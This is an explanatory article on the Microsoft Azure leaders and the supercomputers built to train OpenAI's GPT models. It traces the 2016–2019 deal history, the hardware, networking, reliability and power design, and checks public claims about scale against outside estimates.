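# The Microsoft Azure leaders who built OpenAI's training supercomputers

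## The people, and how Microsoft came to build for OpenAI (2016 to 2019)

Starting in 2019, Microsoft built a series of very large computers in Azure, its cloud-computing business. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT models on them. Microsoft executives Scott Guthrie, Nidhi Chappell and Mark Russinovich became the public faces of this work.

Guthrie was the most senior of them. As executive vice president, he ran the Cloud and AI group, which includes Azure. He made the business case for the machines. In a feature Microsoft published in March 2023, he argued that OpenAI had chosen Azure because nobody else had the right infrastructure.

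Chappell worked closest to the hardware. According to SC20's *Nidhi Chappell*, her speaker biography for a 2020 supercomputing conference, she came to Microsoft after 12 years at Intel, where she led AI product strategy. By then she was head of product for high-performance computing and AI at Azure, and her responsibilities ranged from processors and GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) to the software that schedules jobs on them. By 2023 she was a general manager, and by 2025, according to NVIDIA, she was corporate vice president of Azure AI Infrastructure. She told HPCwire (2023) that her team "co-designed, deployed and then managed" the system on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also described the work as co-design.

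Russinovich is Azure's chief technology officer and has done most of the public explaining of how the machines work. His title is easy to confuse with that of Kevin Scott, who is chief technology officer of Microsoft as a whole. (Scott the surname and Scott Guthrie the first name cause trouble too. In what follows "Scott" always means Kevin Scott.)

Plenty of other people have a claim to the credit:

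- Kevin Scott made the case inside Microsoft for investing in OpenAI.
- Jason Zander, Azure's chief in 2017, worked out what OpenAI's requests would cost.
- Phil Waymouth, a senior director for strategic partnerships, helped negotiate the deal with OpenAI.
- Eric Boyd, corporate vice president for AI Platform, turned what Microsoft learned from OpenAI into a standard product for other customers.
- OpenAI's own engineers told Microsoft what their training jobs needed and shared in the design.
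- Nvidia supplied the GPUs and the network that joined them.

### Why a large model needs one machine

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. One GPU would take far too long to do this, so engineers divide the work among thousands. The GPUs sit in servers, called nodes, and a fast network joins the nodes into a cluster.

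In the simplest arrangement every GPU holds a copy of the model and reads its own share of the text. Each works out how the parameters ought to change. Then all the GPUs pool their answers, and every copy of the model receives the same averaged correction. Engineers call this step all-reduce, and no GPU can start the next round until it finishes. (Models too big for one GPU need splitting as well, which adds still more traffic.)

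The first consequence is that each round takes as long as the slowest GPU needs to finish it. If 9,999 GPUs finish in one second and the ten-thousandth takes 1.2 seconds, the round takes 1.2 seconds, and the other 9,999 are idle for a sixth of that time.

The other is that a slow network can leave a fast chip idle. For a model with 340 million parameters, small by today's standards, each correction comes to 680 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that once takes about 0.03 seconds over a link of 200 gigabits per second, the speed Chappell's team was offering in 2020. Over a 10-gigabit link it takes more than half a second, and a training run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. This is why Azure's training clusters use InfiniBand, a high-speed, low-delay network that came out of scientific supercomputing, and why Chappell stresses the network as much as the GPUs. She also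 stresses reliability, because the whole cluster has to run for weeks.

Running a finished model to answer someone's question is called inference, and it is less demanding than training. Each request is a separate small job, so the work can happen in many places at once. By 2023 Microsoft had GPUs for inference across a network of data centers in more than 60 regions. Chappell expected the difference between training and inference to narrow as models grew, because a model spread over several GPUs needs a fast network for inference too.

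An ordinary cloud is closer to the inference case, because many customers rent servers that exchange little data with one another. So OpenAI was asking for something Azure did not sell. In 2019, Microsoft had nothing like the machine OpenAI needed and wasn't sure it could build one that big without it breaking, according to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023).

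### Cheap GPUs and a refusal, 2016 to 2018

Most public knowledge of how the two companies began working together comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's nonprofit mission. A large batch of internal emails became public in January 2026, and more followed during the trial in May.

These emails need to be read with care. GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 documents, called the January batch "a partial record selected to support his claims". The emails are good evidence for what they contain, because their writers wrote them at the time and did not expect an audience, but they are poor evidence for anything they leave out. The verdict did not settle how to read them, because the defendants won on the statute of limitations, as The American Lawyer (2026) notes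 in an interview with their lawyers.

OpenAI started out on Amazon's cloud. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, Amazon was providing $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract up for renewal that September. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, which was about to launch its own GPU service. It predicted in the deck that having OpenAI on the service would create a "halo effect." Microsoft offered $60 million of Azure services for $10 million. Altman described the offer to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing, the difference between the two figures.

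PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Azure listed a GPU at $1.15 an hour and OpenAI paid $0.24. If OpenAI had spent the full $60 million on GPUs at the list price, it would have had about 52 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,000 GPUs continuously for three years. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over those three years. But Brett Tanzer, one of the Microsoft executives on the thread, wrote that OpenAI was using up its allowance twice as fast as planned.

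OpenAI was training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, and says this work showed it would need far more computing than it had imagined. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to pitch an expansion to 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. In August, after OpenAI's program had won a match, Altman asked Nadella for a partnership on the five-against-five version of the game. He wrote that it would take "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices", and that OpenAI could fund some of that "but not that much". At $1.15 an hour, $300 million buys around 260 million GPU-hours, or 30,000 GPUs for a year.

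Zander wanted to go ahead with the deal if it broke even or if Microsoft could reasonably write off the loss as marketing. He thought Altman's and Musk's names would help Azure, and he saw a benefit in being forced to build at that scale. Then he saw that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, ten times the projected loss on the 2016 contract, "which frankly makes it a non-starter". That figure was blacked out in the version of the email released in January 2026 but appeared in the one released in May. Zander told Nadella that to justify the price, the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in new revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently some other way. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes this condition.

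Altman returned with a smaller proposal, offering a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and access to OpenAI's technology in return for more sponsorship. The Xbox team liked it, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits involved.

By January 2018 the argument had moved on from price. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware to OpenAI and learning nothing it could use in its own work. Scott wrote more bluntly that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning that any cloud with the same chips would have done as well. He was "highly skeptical" that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, was about to arrive. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had seen no sign of a breakthrough when he visited OpenAI about a year earlier.

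The best argument for continuing was fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. Zander's worst case, also quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), was that OpenAI would leave and then give a competitor some big innovation. OpenAI took the Dota 2 work to Google instead of Amazon.

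### What changed by 2019

Google was also the reason Scott changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he sent Nadella and Bill Gates the message in Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). It surfaced in the US antitrust case against Google, not in Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune covered it at the time in Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024).

Scott admitted that he had made a mistake by being dismissive while the leading AI laboratories were competing at games. They had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the design to work from but still needed about six months to train its own, "because our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, which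 gave it a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the results in Google Search and in Gmail's auto-complete. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that Scott's email explained why he wanted to do the deal "and also why we will then ensure our infra folks execute". Scott had identified a weakness in infrastructure, and money for OpenAI would not fix it unless Microsoft's engineers could build the machines.

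That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, which GeekWire reported from the trial, they said Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and needed a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose jobs were big enough to show Microsoft what it should build. The proposal addressed the 2018 complaint that Microsoft was learning nothing from renting GPUs to OpenAI, because that learning was now a large part of what Microsoft was paying for.

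Microsoft also had other motives. Hood thought most of the money would come from Azure revenue rather than from the investment itself. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott had come to see OpenAI's research on large language models as more promising than the alternatives. Sherwood News interprets the emails as showing that Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. That fits the 2018 thread well enough but not the June 2019 message, where the rival is Google. Much of that message is still redacted, so Scott may have had further reasons. Gates opposed the deal and wanted Microsoft to do the work itself.

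The companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and would get exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, along with a commercial license to its technology. Nadella testified in 2026, GeekWire reported, that the deal was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams would have less computing power. Microsoft announced the first machine built under the deal in 2020, and it went to OpenAI.

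Nadella did not name the "infra folks", and press accounts of the Musk exhibits do not mention Guthrie, Chappell or Russinovich. None of the three appears in GeekWire's long reconstruction from the January documents or in the exhibit-by-exhibit list in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The Verge's list stops at 1 May, before the thread about the $300 million request came out in full. According to PC Gamer, Nadella first sent that thread to Tanzer, Zander, Jason Graefe and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist. More executives joined later and the reports name only some of them, so Guthrie, Chappell or Russinovich could have been copied in. Guthrie would be the most likely, since Azure was his business.

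This evidence suggests that Nadella and Scott made the decision to back OpenAI, that Hood handled the money, and that Zander had turned down an earlier, worse offer. The exhibits don't show who designed the machines, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's promises and the lawyers had little reason to look for engineering emails.

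## The first two supercomputers, for GPT-3 and GPT-4 (2019 to early 2023)

Microsoft announced OpenAI's first supercomputer in May 2020 at Build, its annual developer conference. The machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. Microsoft said it ranked among the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

Kevin Scott, Altman and Waymouth spoke about the machine in that announcement, but Guthrie, Chappell and Russinovich don't appear in it. Chappell had joined Microsoft only in June 2019, a month before the OpenAI deal became public, according to Timothy Prickett Morgan, who interviewed her in March 2023 for The Next Platform, a trade publication on supercomputing.

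### Would it have made the top five?

To get a machine onto the TOP500 list, its owner runs Linpack, a program that solves an enormous set of linear equations, and submits the speed. Microsoft never submitted a result for this machine. Russinovich said at Build 2024 that it would have been in the top five "if we'd submitted it" (quoted by Glenn Lockwood, who collects Microsoft's public statements about its supercomputers). Russinovich left out that condition on a slide in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, where he labeled the 2020 machine "#5 supercomputer" and a 2023 machine "#3 in TOP500", although only the 2023 machine had a listed score.

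The claim is easy to check, though. The same slide identifies the GPUs as V100s. Linpack uses double precision, meaning 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia rated the V100 at up to 7.8 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for that kind of arithmetic:

10,000 GPUs × 7.8 teraflops = 78 petaflops

That is a theoretical peak, which no machine reaches in practice. Summit, a US government supercomputer that also ran on V100s, scored 149 petaflops out of a theoretical peak of 201, or 74%. At the same efficiency, OpenAI's machine would have scored about 58 petaflops.

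On the TOP500 list of November 2019, Frontera, a machine in Texas, held fifth place with 23.5 petaflops, and China's Tianhe-2A held fourth with 61.4. Microsoft's claim holds up comfortably, since OpenAI's machine would have beaten Frontera with anything above 30% of its peak performance. A month after the announcement, Japan's Fugaku entered the list at number one, which would have pushed OpenAI's machine down to sixth.

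The ranking is also a poor guide to how fast the machine could train a language model. Training can use 16-bit numbers for most of the work, and Nvidia rated the V100 at 125 teraflops at that precision, sixteen times its double-precision speed.

### How long GPT-3 took

In the announcement, Microsoft called its own 17-billion-parameter Turing model the largest publicly available language model. Later the same month, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

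"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

At its peak the whole machine could do 10,000 × 125 teraflops, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieved 30% of this:

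3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (0.3 × 1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 837,000 seconds, or 9.7 days

The 30% efficiency is a guess, and at 20% training would have taken about two weeks. Brown and colleagues used only part of the cluster and didn't say how much. At 30% efficiency, a quarter of the cluster would have taken 39 days, and a single V100 would have taken about 265 years.

### The A100 machine and its price

OpenAI's second machine used the A100, Nvidia's next chip. Kevin Scott said at Build 2024 that Microsoft delivered it in 2022 and that it was the machine for GPT-4. Microsoft gave few details until 13 March 2023, when it posted a feature and Bloomberg published a long report, which TechCentral carried. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day.

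Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had strung together "tens of thousands" of A100s. Guthrie would not give a cost for that project, but said "it's probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. He was not referring to the V100 machine, which Microsoft announced as already built in May 2020, the same month Nvidia launched the A100. The report moves straight from the 2019 investment to the A100s, so readers could mistakenly attach the figure to the earlier machine.

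His answer is plausible. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, estimates that the Iowa cluster where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had about 25,000 A100s. Prickett Morgan put the price of the newer H100 at $20,000 to $30,000 and said it cost two to two and a half times as much as an A100. That makes an A100 roughly $8,000 to $15,000, and 25,000 of them $200 million to $375 million. The servers, network and building would add to that.

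Prickett Morgan also guessed that the largest training system a company like Microsoft could assemble would have 80,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Chappell laughed and declined to comment, except to say that "it is a pretty big number". If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, the guess was three or four times the number of GPUs in the machine that existed then.

### Power, cooling and parts

In an ordinary data center, customers are rarely all busy at the same moment, so their demand for power evens out. Demand doesn't even out in a training job, because all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait together for the all-reduce step. If 25,000 A100s start at once, at 400 watts each, they draw 10 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment. Guthrie compared it to running a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner at the same time in one kitchen. Microsoft had to change how it positioned servers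 on the racks and plan where the machines stood relative to the power supplies.

SemiAnalysis estimates the Iowa cluster's total power at about 19 megawatts, which is 760 watts per GPU. The processors, network, cooling and other equipment would therefore have needed almost as much power as the GPUs.

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Alistair Speirs, director of Azure global infrastructure, said Microsoft used evaporative cooling, with outside air in cooler climates and "high-tech swamp coolers" in hot ones. Waymouth said Microsoft and its partners added GPUs in increments to see how far they could push the cooling, the battery backup and the generators.

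Guthrie's part is clearest in the supply of equipment. His team held a daily meeting of about two dozen employees, known as the "pit crew", to get computing capacity running sooner. One problem was a shortage of cable trays, the baskets that hold the cables coming off the machines, so they designed a new tray that Microsoft could make itself or buy elsewhere. They also looked for ways to fit more servers into existing buildings instead of waiting for new ones.

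### The network

Chappell called the InfiniBand network a "full fat tree" but said little else about its layout. In a tree network, the servers plug into a bottom layer of switches, which connect to a layer above, and so on upward. Traffic between servers on different bottom switches has to go up the tree and back down. A cheaper tree has fewer links toward the top, so this traffic queues. In a full fat tree, each switch below the top has as much capacity upward as downward, so in principle any GPU can send to any other at full speed.

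If every switch has 64 ports, and each bottom switch uses 32 for GPUs and 32 for links upward, two layers can join at most 2,048 GPUs. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536, but it is expensive because it requires more switches and many more cables. Lockwood argues that only training justifies the third layer, because inference doesn't need that many GPUs joined together.

Prickett Morgan asked why Microsoft didn't use Nvidia's NVLink, which could join 256 of the newer H100s more tightly than InfiniBand could. Chappell answered that OpenAI's training ran on far more than 256 GPUs. With NVLink, programmers would have to keep track of which GPUs were in the same fast group and write their software to account for it, while InfiniBand let them treat all the GPUs alike.

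Chappell also said Microsoft bought standard Nvidia parts but ran them "at a scale that they had not tested", and so became a testbed for Nvidia. In Microsoft's feature she made the same point about the makers of the networking equipment. She said Nvidia had built its parts for speed, and that such hardware is not always the best at scale. She had an obvious interest in making Azure's experience look hard to copy, but her account does explain why Microsoft couldn't just buy a working design.

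### When one GPU fails

Chappell joked that her job was to get the Chicago Symphony and the New York Philharmonic to play together. Each round of training has to wait for every GPU, so "if a single GPU goes down, that's a problem".

Failures that hardly matter on one server become routine on a large cluster. Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, from their experience as Nvidia engineers, that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% is "a daily guarantee". The illustration below treats that rate as each GPU's daily chance of failing and assumes that failures are independent. It does not use data from OpenAI's machines.

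| GPUs in the job | Expected failures per day | Chance of a day with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

"Guarantee" is a little strong for 10,000 GPUs, where the chance of at least one failure in a day is 63%, but over a month a failure is almost certain. At this rate a single GPU would last 27 years on average, so the chips in the example are very reliable, and failures are frequent only because there are so many of them.

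The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. After a failure, engineers replace the broken server and restart the job from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since. At two and a half failures a day on 25,000 GPUs, a run with a checkpoint every four hours would lose two hours of work per failure on average, or about a fifth of the machine's time. A checkpoint every half hour would cut the loss to under 3%, but saving also takes time, so engineers have to balance the time spent saving against the work lost in failures.

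In 2023, Russinovich presented Project Forge, a Microsoft scheduler, which is software that decides which job runs on which GPUs. ITPro Today's *Microsoft CTO Details Azure Cloud Innovation and Future at Build 2023* reports that Microsoft had earlier called it Singularity, and quotes Russinovich as saying its purpose was "making the most use of expensive GPU resources". *Singularity*, a paper Russinovich co-wrote with Katiyar, Modi and others, describes a scheduler that can interrupt a job, or give it more or fewer GPUs, without affecting its results. Simon Bisson, reporting on a Russinovich talk, writes that Forge treats all of Azure's AI chips as a single pool.

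Jobs need to be able to resume after an interruption or a failure. Forge handles both cases with what Microsoft calls transparent checkpointing, in which the scheduler saves a job's state without the job's programmers having to arrange it. Endicott, in *Microsoft's Singularity aims to reduce the cost of artificial intelligence*, contrasts this with systems that have to start again from scratch, a serious matter when training takes weeks. Russinovich included a demonstration in a 2023 video for Microsoft Mechanics, the company's series for IT staff. NVIDIA's *New Video*, which summarizes the video, calls server failures and "network flaps" (links that drop out and come back) inevitable in large-scale training.

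Chappell said Microsoft had built in enough resilience "so your job never fails". That can't be literally true of a machine this size, but it makes sense if she meant that the job resumes after parts fail.

It is less clear how much of this OpenAI used. Microsoft designed Singularity to share GPUs among many jobs, and a company with a cluster to itself needs that less. It still needs checkpoints, but its engineers can write their own.

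### Was it ordinary Azure?

Microsoft has described OpenAI's machines both as special and as something any customer could have. In 2020 it said that it had built the first one "exclusively for OpenAI" and designed it specifically to train that company's models. In 2023 Guthrie said, "We didn't build them a custom thing — it started off as a custom thing", and added that Microsoft had always meant to generalize it. Boyd also said that the clusters began as special-purpose and later became the standard.

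Prickett Morgan asked Chappell whether OpenAI's training ran on the same Azure that other customers used or on separate equipment. She replied that "everything is running on Azure public infrastructure" and that Microsoft's own teams didn't get it first either.

She then narrowed this considerably, saying that a customer could rent 4,000 GPUs on one InfiniBand network as a public offering. Microsoft extended the network to 6,000 GPUs or more for the few customers who wanted them, and built still larger systems for those with "sophisticated needs". She thought even 4,000 would probably not have been possible two years earlier. She said Microsoft used the same building blocks for every customer and varied only the number it supplied.

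So the machine was not standard, although its parts were. Microsoft also sold A100 clusters to the public, and its *Azure announces general availability of scale-out NVIDIA A100 GPU Clusters* billed them as the fastest public cloud supercomputer. In November 2021, Voyager, a Microsoft cluster built from the same type of server, ranked tenth on the TOP500. According to Lockwood, Voyager's Linpack run used 264 servers. At eight GPUs each, that is 2,112 GPUs, about a twelfth of SemiAnalysis's estimate for Iowa.

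The building also seems to have been ordinary. In *CLSAC talk track*, Lockwood shows a satellite photo of "a standard Microsoft datacenter" that houses a very large A100 supercomputer, and contrasts it with the dense, liquid-cooled machines that governments buy.

Chappell's claim therefore fairly describes the A100 generation, if "public infrastructure" means the type of server and network. It fits the 2020 machine less well, because Microsoft described that machine as dedicated, although it offered other customers the same kinds of chips and networks at the time. By March 2023, OpenAI no longer had exclusive use of the resources Microsoft had built for it. Microsoft was also using them to train and run its own models, including the one behind Bing's chatbot.

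### Three hundred racks on eBay

Some physical evidence turned up in October 2026, when a dealer called Core 4 Solutions offered a used AI supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reported that it had 300 racks, 9,600 A100 GPUs and 4,200 AMD processors.

Lockwood gives exactly twice as many, 2,400 servers with 19,200 GPUs. The listing's description, which he reproduces, supports the smaller number. It specifies 1,200 GPU servers, four to a rack, with eight GPUs in each, which makes 9,600 GPUs. According to ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), each rack also held three management servers, and every server had two processors. The processor total also fits, since seven servers per rack with two processors each, across 300 racks, makes 4,200.

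Lockwood may have been counting a larger stock. He also says, citing an article from the dealer's parent company with "21,000 GPUs" in its title, that the stock included both the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100. The eBay servers all had the 40-gigabyte version. If the listing covered only part of what the company had bought, both numbers could be right, and the full stock would be close to the 25,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for Iowa.

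The hardware fits what Microsoft's executives had described. Each GPU server had eight network cards of 200 gigabits per second, or 1,600 in total, four times the figure for the 2020 machine. Each rack held only four GPU servers, possibly because Microsoft was spreading out the electrical load. The asking price works out to about $6,200 per GPU, including the servers, racks and network cards.

The servers almost certainly came from Microsoft, because they contain a network card called Longs Peak, which Lockwood identifies as Azure's own design. The card also supports Chappell's account, since it means Microsoft had fitted a large A100 cluster with ordinary Azure parts.

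It is unclear whether the racks came from OpenAI's machine. Microsoft had disclosed in September 2023 that it had a supercomputer in Iowa, "among the largest and most powerful in the world". Lockwood suggests that this "may have been" the source, because the dealer's warehouse is nearby in Minnesota. But a dealer who offers to ship 300 racks to any buyer could have brought them in from anywhere, so the warehouse's location is weak evidence for Iowa.

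## The H100 machines and the public claims about scale (2023 to 2024)

Microsoft never submitted a Linpack score for OpenAI's 2020 machine, but in November 2023 it submitted one for part of a newer machine. The system, Eagle, entered the TOP500 in third place with 561 petaflops. It had 14,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, eight in each of its 1,800 servers. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) lists Aurora, built by Intel, in second place with 585 petaflops and Japan's Fugaku in fourth with 442.

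The 2020 machine would have scored about 58 petaflops, by the estimate in the previous section. Eagle had 44% more GPUs and scored almost ten times as much. Each of its GPUs also had its own 400-gigabit network connection, whereas in the 2020 machine all the GPUs in a server shared one connection of that size.

The GPU count comes from Russinovich, because TOP500 lists only "cores", 2,073,600 of them. The two figures agree exactly. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, which TOP500 counts as cores, and each server also has 96 ordinary processor cores:

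14,400 × 132 + 1,800 × 96 = 2,073,600

Eagle's third place is less informative than it seems. At the same speed per GPU, about 80 more servers would have put it ahead of Aurora, which was tested with only half of its final system. The test was also short, since solving a set of 11.8 million equations at 561 petaflops takes 32 minutes. At the failure rate used earlier, one GPU in 10,000 per day, the chance of losing a GPU during that run was about 3%, while engineers should expect about 43 failures in a month of training on the same GPUs.

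That November, Microsoft published another result from a test much closer to OpenAI's work. MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks, one of which briefly trains a model the size of GPT-3. According to Microsoft's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training*, 10,752 H100s in the same type of server finished it in four minutes. Nvidia's own machine, with the same number of GPUs, was only about 2% faster. Azure rents out its hardware through a software layer called virtual machines, so the comparison suggests that this layer slowed training very little.

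The test covers one billion tokens, according to Salvator, in *Acing the Test*. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, so at that pace the full job would take

300 × 4 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

The estimate for the whole 2020 machine was 9.7 days.

Neither benchmark covered everything Microsoft was building. In Microsoft Mechanics' *What runs GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot?*, a video from May 2024, Russinovich said the system was for training OpenAI's next generation of large models and that the 14,400 GPUs were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer". Microsoft hasn't entered a larger part of the system since. Eagle still has the same score, and by November 2026 it had fallen to seventh, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*.

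### Five Eagles a month

Russinovich's boldest claims came at Build 2024, six months after Eagle's debut. He said Microsoft was now "deploying the equivalent of five of those supercomputers every single month". Lockwood's *Azure supercomputers* also quotes him as saying, "We've built 30x the size of our AI infrastructure since November". The arithmetic is simple:

5 × 14,400 = 72,000 H100s a month

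6 × 72,000 = 432,000 H100s in six months, or 30 Eagles

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also worked out the monthly figure of 72,000.

The 30 in the "30x" sentence has to be a number of Eagles, because the literal meaning, that Microsoft's whole stock of AI hardware had grown thirtyfold, is impossible. A forum post, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, cites estimates that Microsoft got 150,000 H100s in 2023. Thirty times that is 4.5 million, but Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s to all its customers from the start of 2022 to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Bisson (2024) took the 30 to mean more than 30 separate supercomputers, but Russinovich had said "the equivalent of", which could also describe many smaller clusters.

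Russinovich was certainly describing more than one machine when he said that "our AI system" was "orders of magnitude bigger" than it had been in November, although his wording made it easy to think otherwise. The video's host called it the world's largest AI supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics noticed that Eagle's score had not changed on the new TOP500 list and concluded that he meant Azure's capacity more broadly. That must be right, because Epoch AI estimates that even the largest AI data center in August 2024, one of Google's, had the computing power of 80,000 H100s.

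Much of the new capacity can't have been for OpenAI either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, for research, training and inference combined. That increase of 283,000 in twelve months is well short of the 432,000 that Microsoft supposedly added in six months.

Russinovich said in the same video that inference was "where we see the most growth in demand". Microsoft was running its Copilot assistants for 60% of the Fortune 500 and renting out models to other companies. Inference can run wherever there is room, and Microsoft can pack the servers for it more tightly because its power use rises and falls, while training keeps the GPUs near full power for the whole run. Russinovich's slides put the power headroom at 3% for training and 21% for inference. Microsoft planned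 to use that headroom and slow the servers down if power ran short, which he said would fit 30% more servers into existing clusters.

### Did Microsoft buy that many?

The best-known outside figure comes from the market research firm Omdia, which estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024 (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and the later H200. ByteDance and Tencent came next with about 230,000 each, followed by Meta with 224,000, Amazon with 196,000 and Google with 169,000.

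Omdia's total supports the general size of Russinovich's claim, but not its details. It averages about 40,000 GPUs a month, as many as in 2.8 Eagles.

Other estimates come out in the same region. In November 2023 Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, wrote for SemiAnalysis that Microsoft was directly buying more than 400,000 GPUs for the following year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has about 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024 and gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If its share of the chips was the same, it bought about 567,000. (Epoch AI used Omdia's numbers as one of its inputs, so this is only partly a separate check.)

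| Basis | GPUs in 2024 | Eagles per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, forecast | over 400,000 | over 2.3 |
| Omdia | 485,000 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, share of sales | about 567,000 | 3.3 |
| Russinovich's rate, if it held all year | 864,000 | 5 |

The six-month total is harder to accept than the monthly rate. If Microsoft received 150,000 H100s in 2023 and half of Omdia's 485,000 by the middle of 2024, it received about 392,000 over those eighteen months. Russinovich's statement implies that it installed 432,000 in six months. Microsoft probably didn't have many uninstalled chips in stock, since Nadella said it was "definitely constrained in ’24".

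Chips that Omdia didn't count may explain some of the gap. Russinovich spoke of equivalents, and Azure was also installing AMD's GPUs. Patel and Nishball expected tens of thousands more GPUs to come through deals with CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle, which rent out their own. Omdia's estimates could also be too low. Epoch AI points out that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, 50% more than Omdia estimated for it, though Meta never confirmed that it bought that many.

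The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's pace was five Eagles a month in May 2024 and that the "30x" came from multiplying that pace by six, even though Microsoft had been slower in the winter.

None of this shows how many of the GPUs went to OpenAI. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* says the same of Omdia's figure, and estimates the purchase cost almost $15 billion, assuming $30,000 per GPU.

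### Servers or GPUs?

In the same Build talk, Russinovich said the only real difference between OpenAI's supercomputers and what Microsoft offered the public was the size of the InfiniBand domain, the group of servers joined by one InfiniBand network. OpenAI's domain covered the whole machine, "tens of thousands of servers". Bisson reports that Russinovich put other customers' domains at 1,000 to 2,000 servers, which he equated with 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs.

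Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, thinks the second figure is wrong and that Russinovich probably meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs. Each server holds eight GPUs, so mixing up the two changes the answer eightfold:

| | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| As Russinovich said it | 1,000 to 2,000 | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| As Lockwood corrects it | 125 to 250 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

He argues that most customers weren't training anything big enough to justify the cost of the third layer of switches, which the network needs above about 2,000 GPUs.

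Russinovich gave both a server count and a GPU count, and they roughly match, so the error was more than one wrong word. He may have remembered the wrong unit and then converted it. In March 2023, Chappell gave figures of 4,000 GPUs as standard and 6,000 or more for a few customers. These fall between the two versions, so Lockwood seems right that Russinovich overstated the standard size, though perhaps not by the full factor of eight.

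If Russinovich's figure were right, a standard Azure cluster would have been about as big as Eagle, and "the only difference" would be small. But by Lockwood's figure, Eagle was at least seven times the size of a standard cluster.

The same slip may affect what Russinovich said about OpenAI, though Lockwood's correction doesn't cover that statement. Tens of thousands of GPUs would be believable, but even 20,000 servers would hold 160,000 GPUs, twice the capacity of the largest site Epoch AI could find that August.

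### A shark, an orca and a whale

Kevin Scott also talked about scale at Build 2024, but said he would do it "without mentioning numbers". He compared the 2020 machine that trained GPT-3 to a shark, the machine Microsoft delivered in 2022 to train GPT-4 to an orca, and the one it had just deployed to a whale. He said the newest machine was "hard at work right now" on what would come next.

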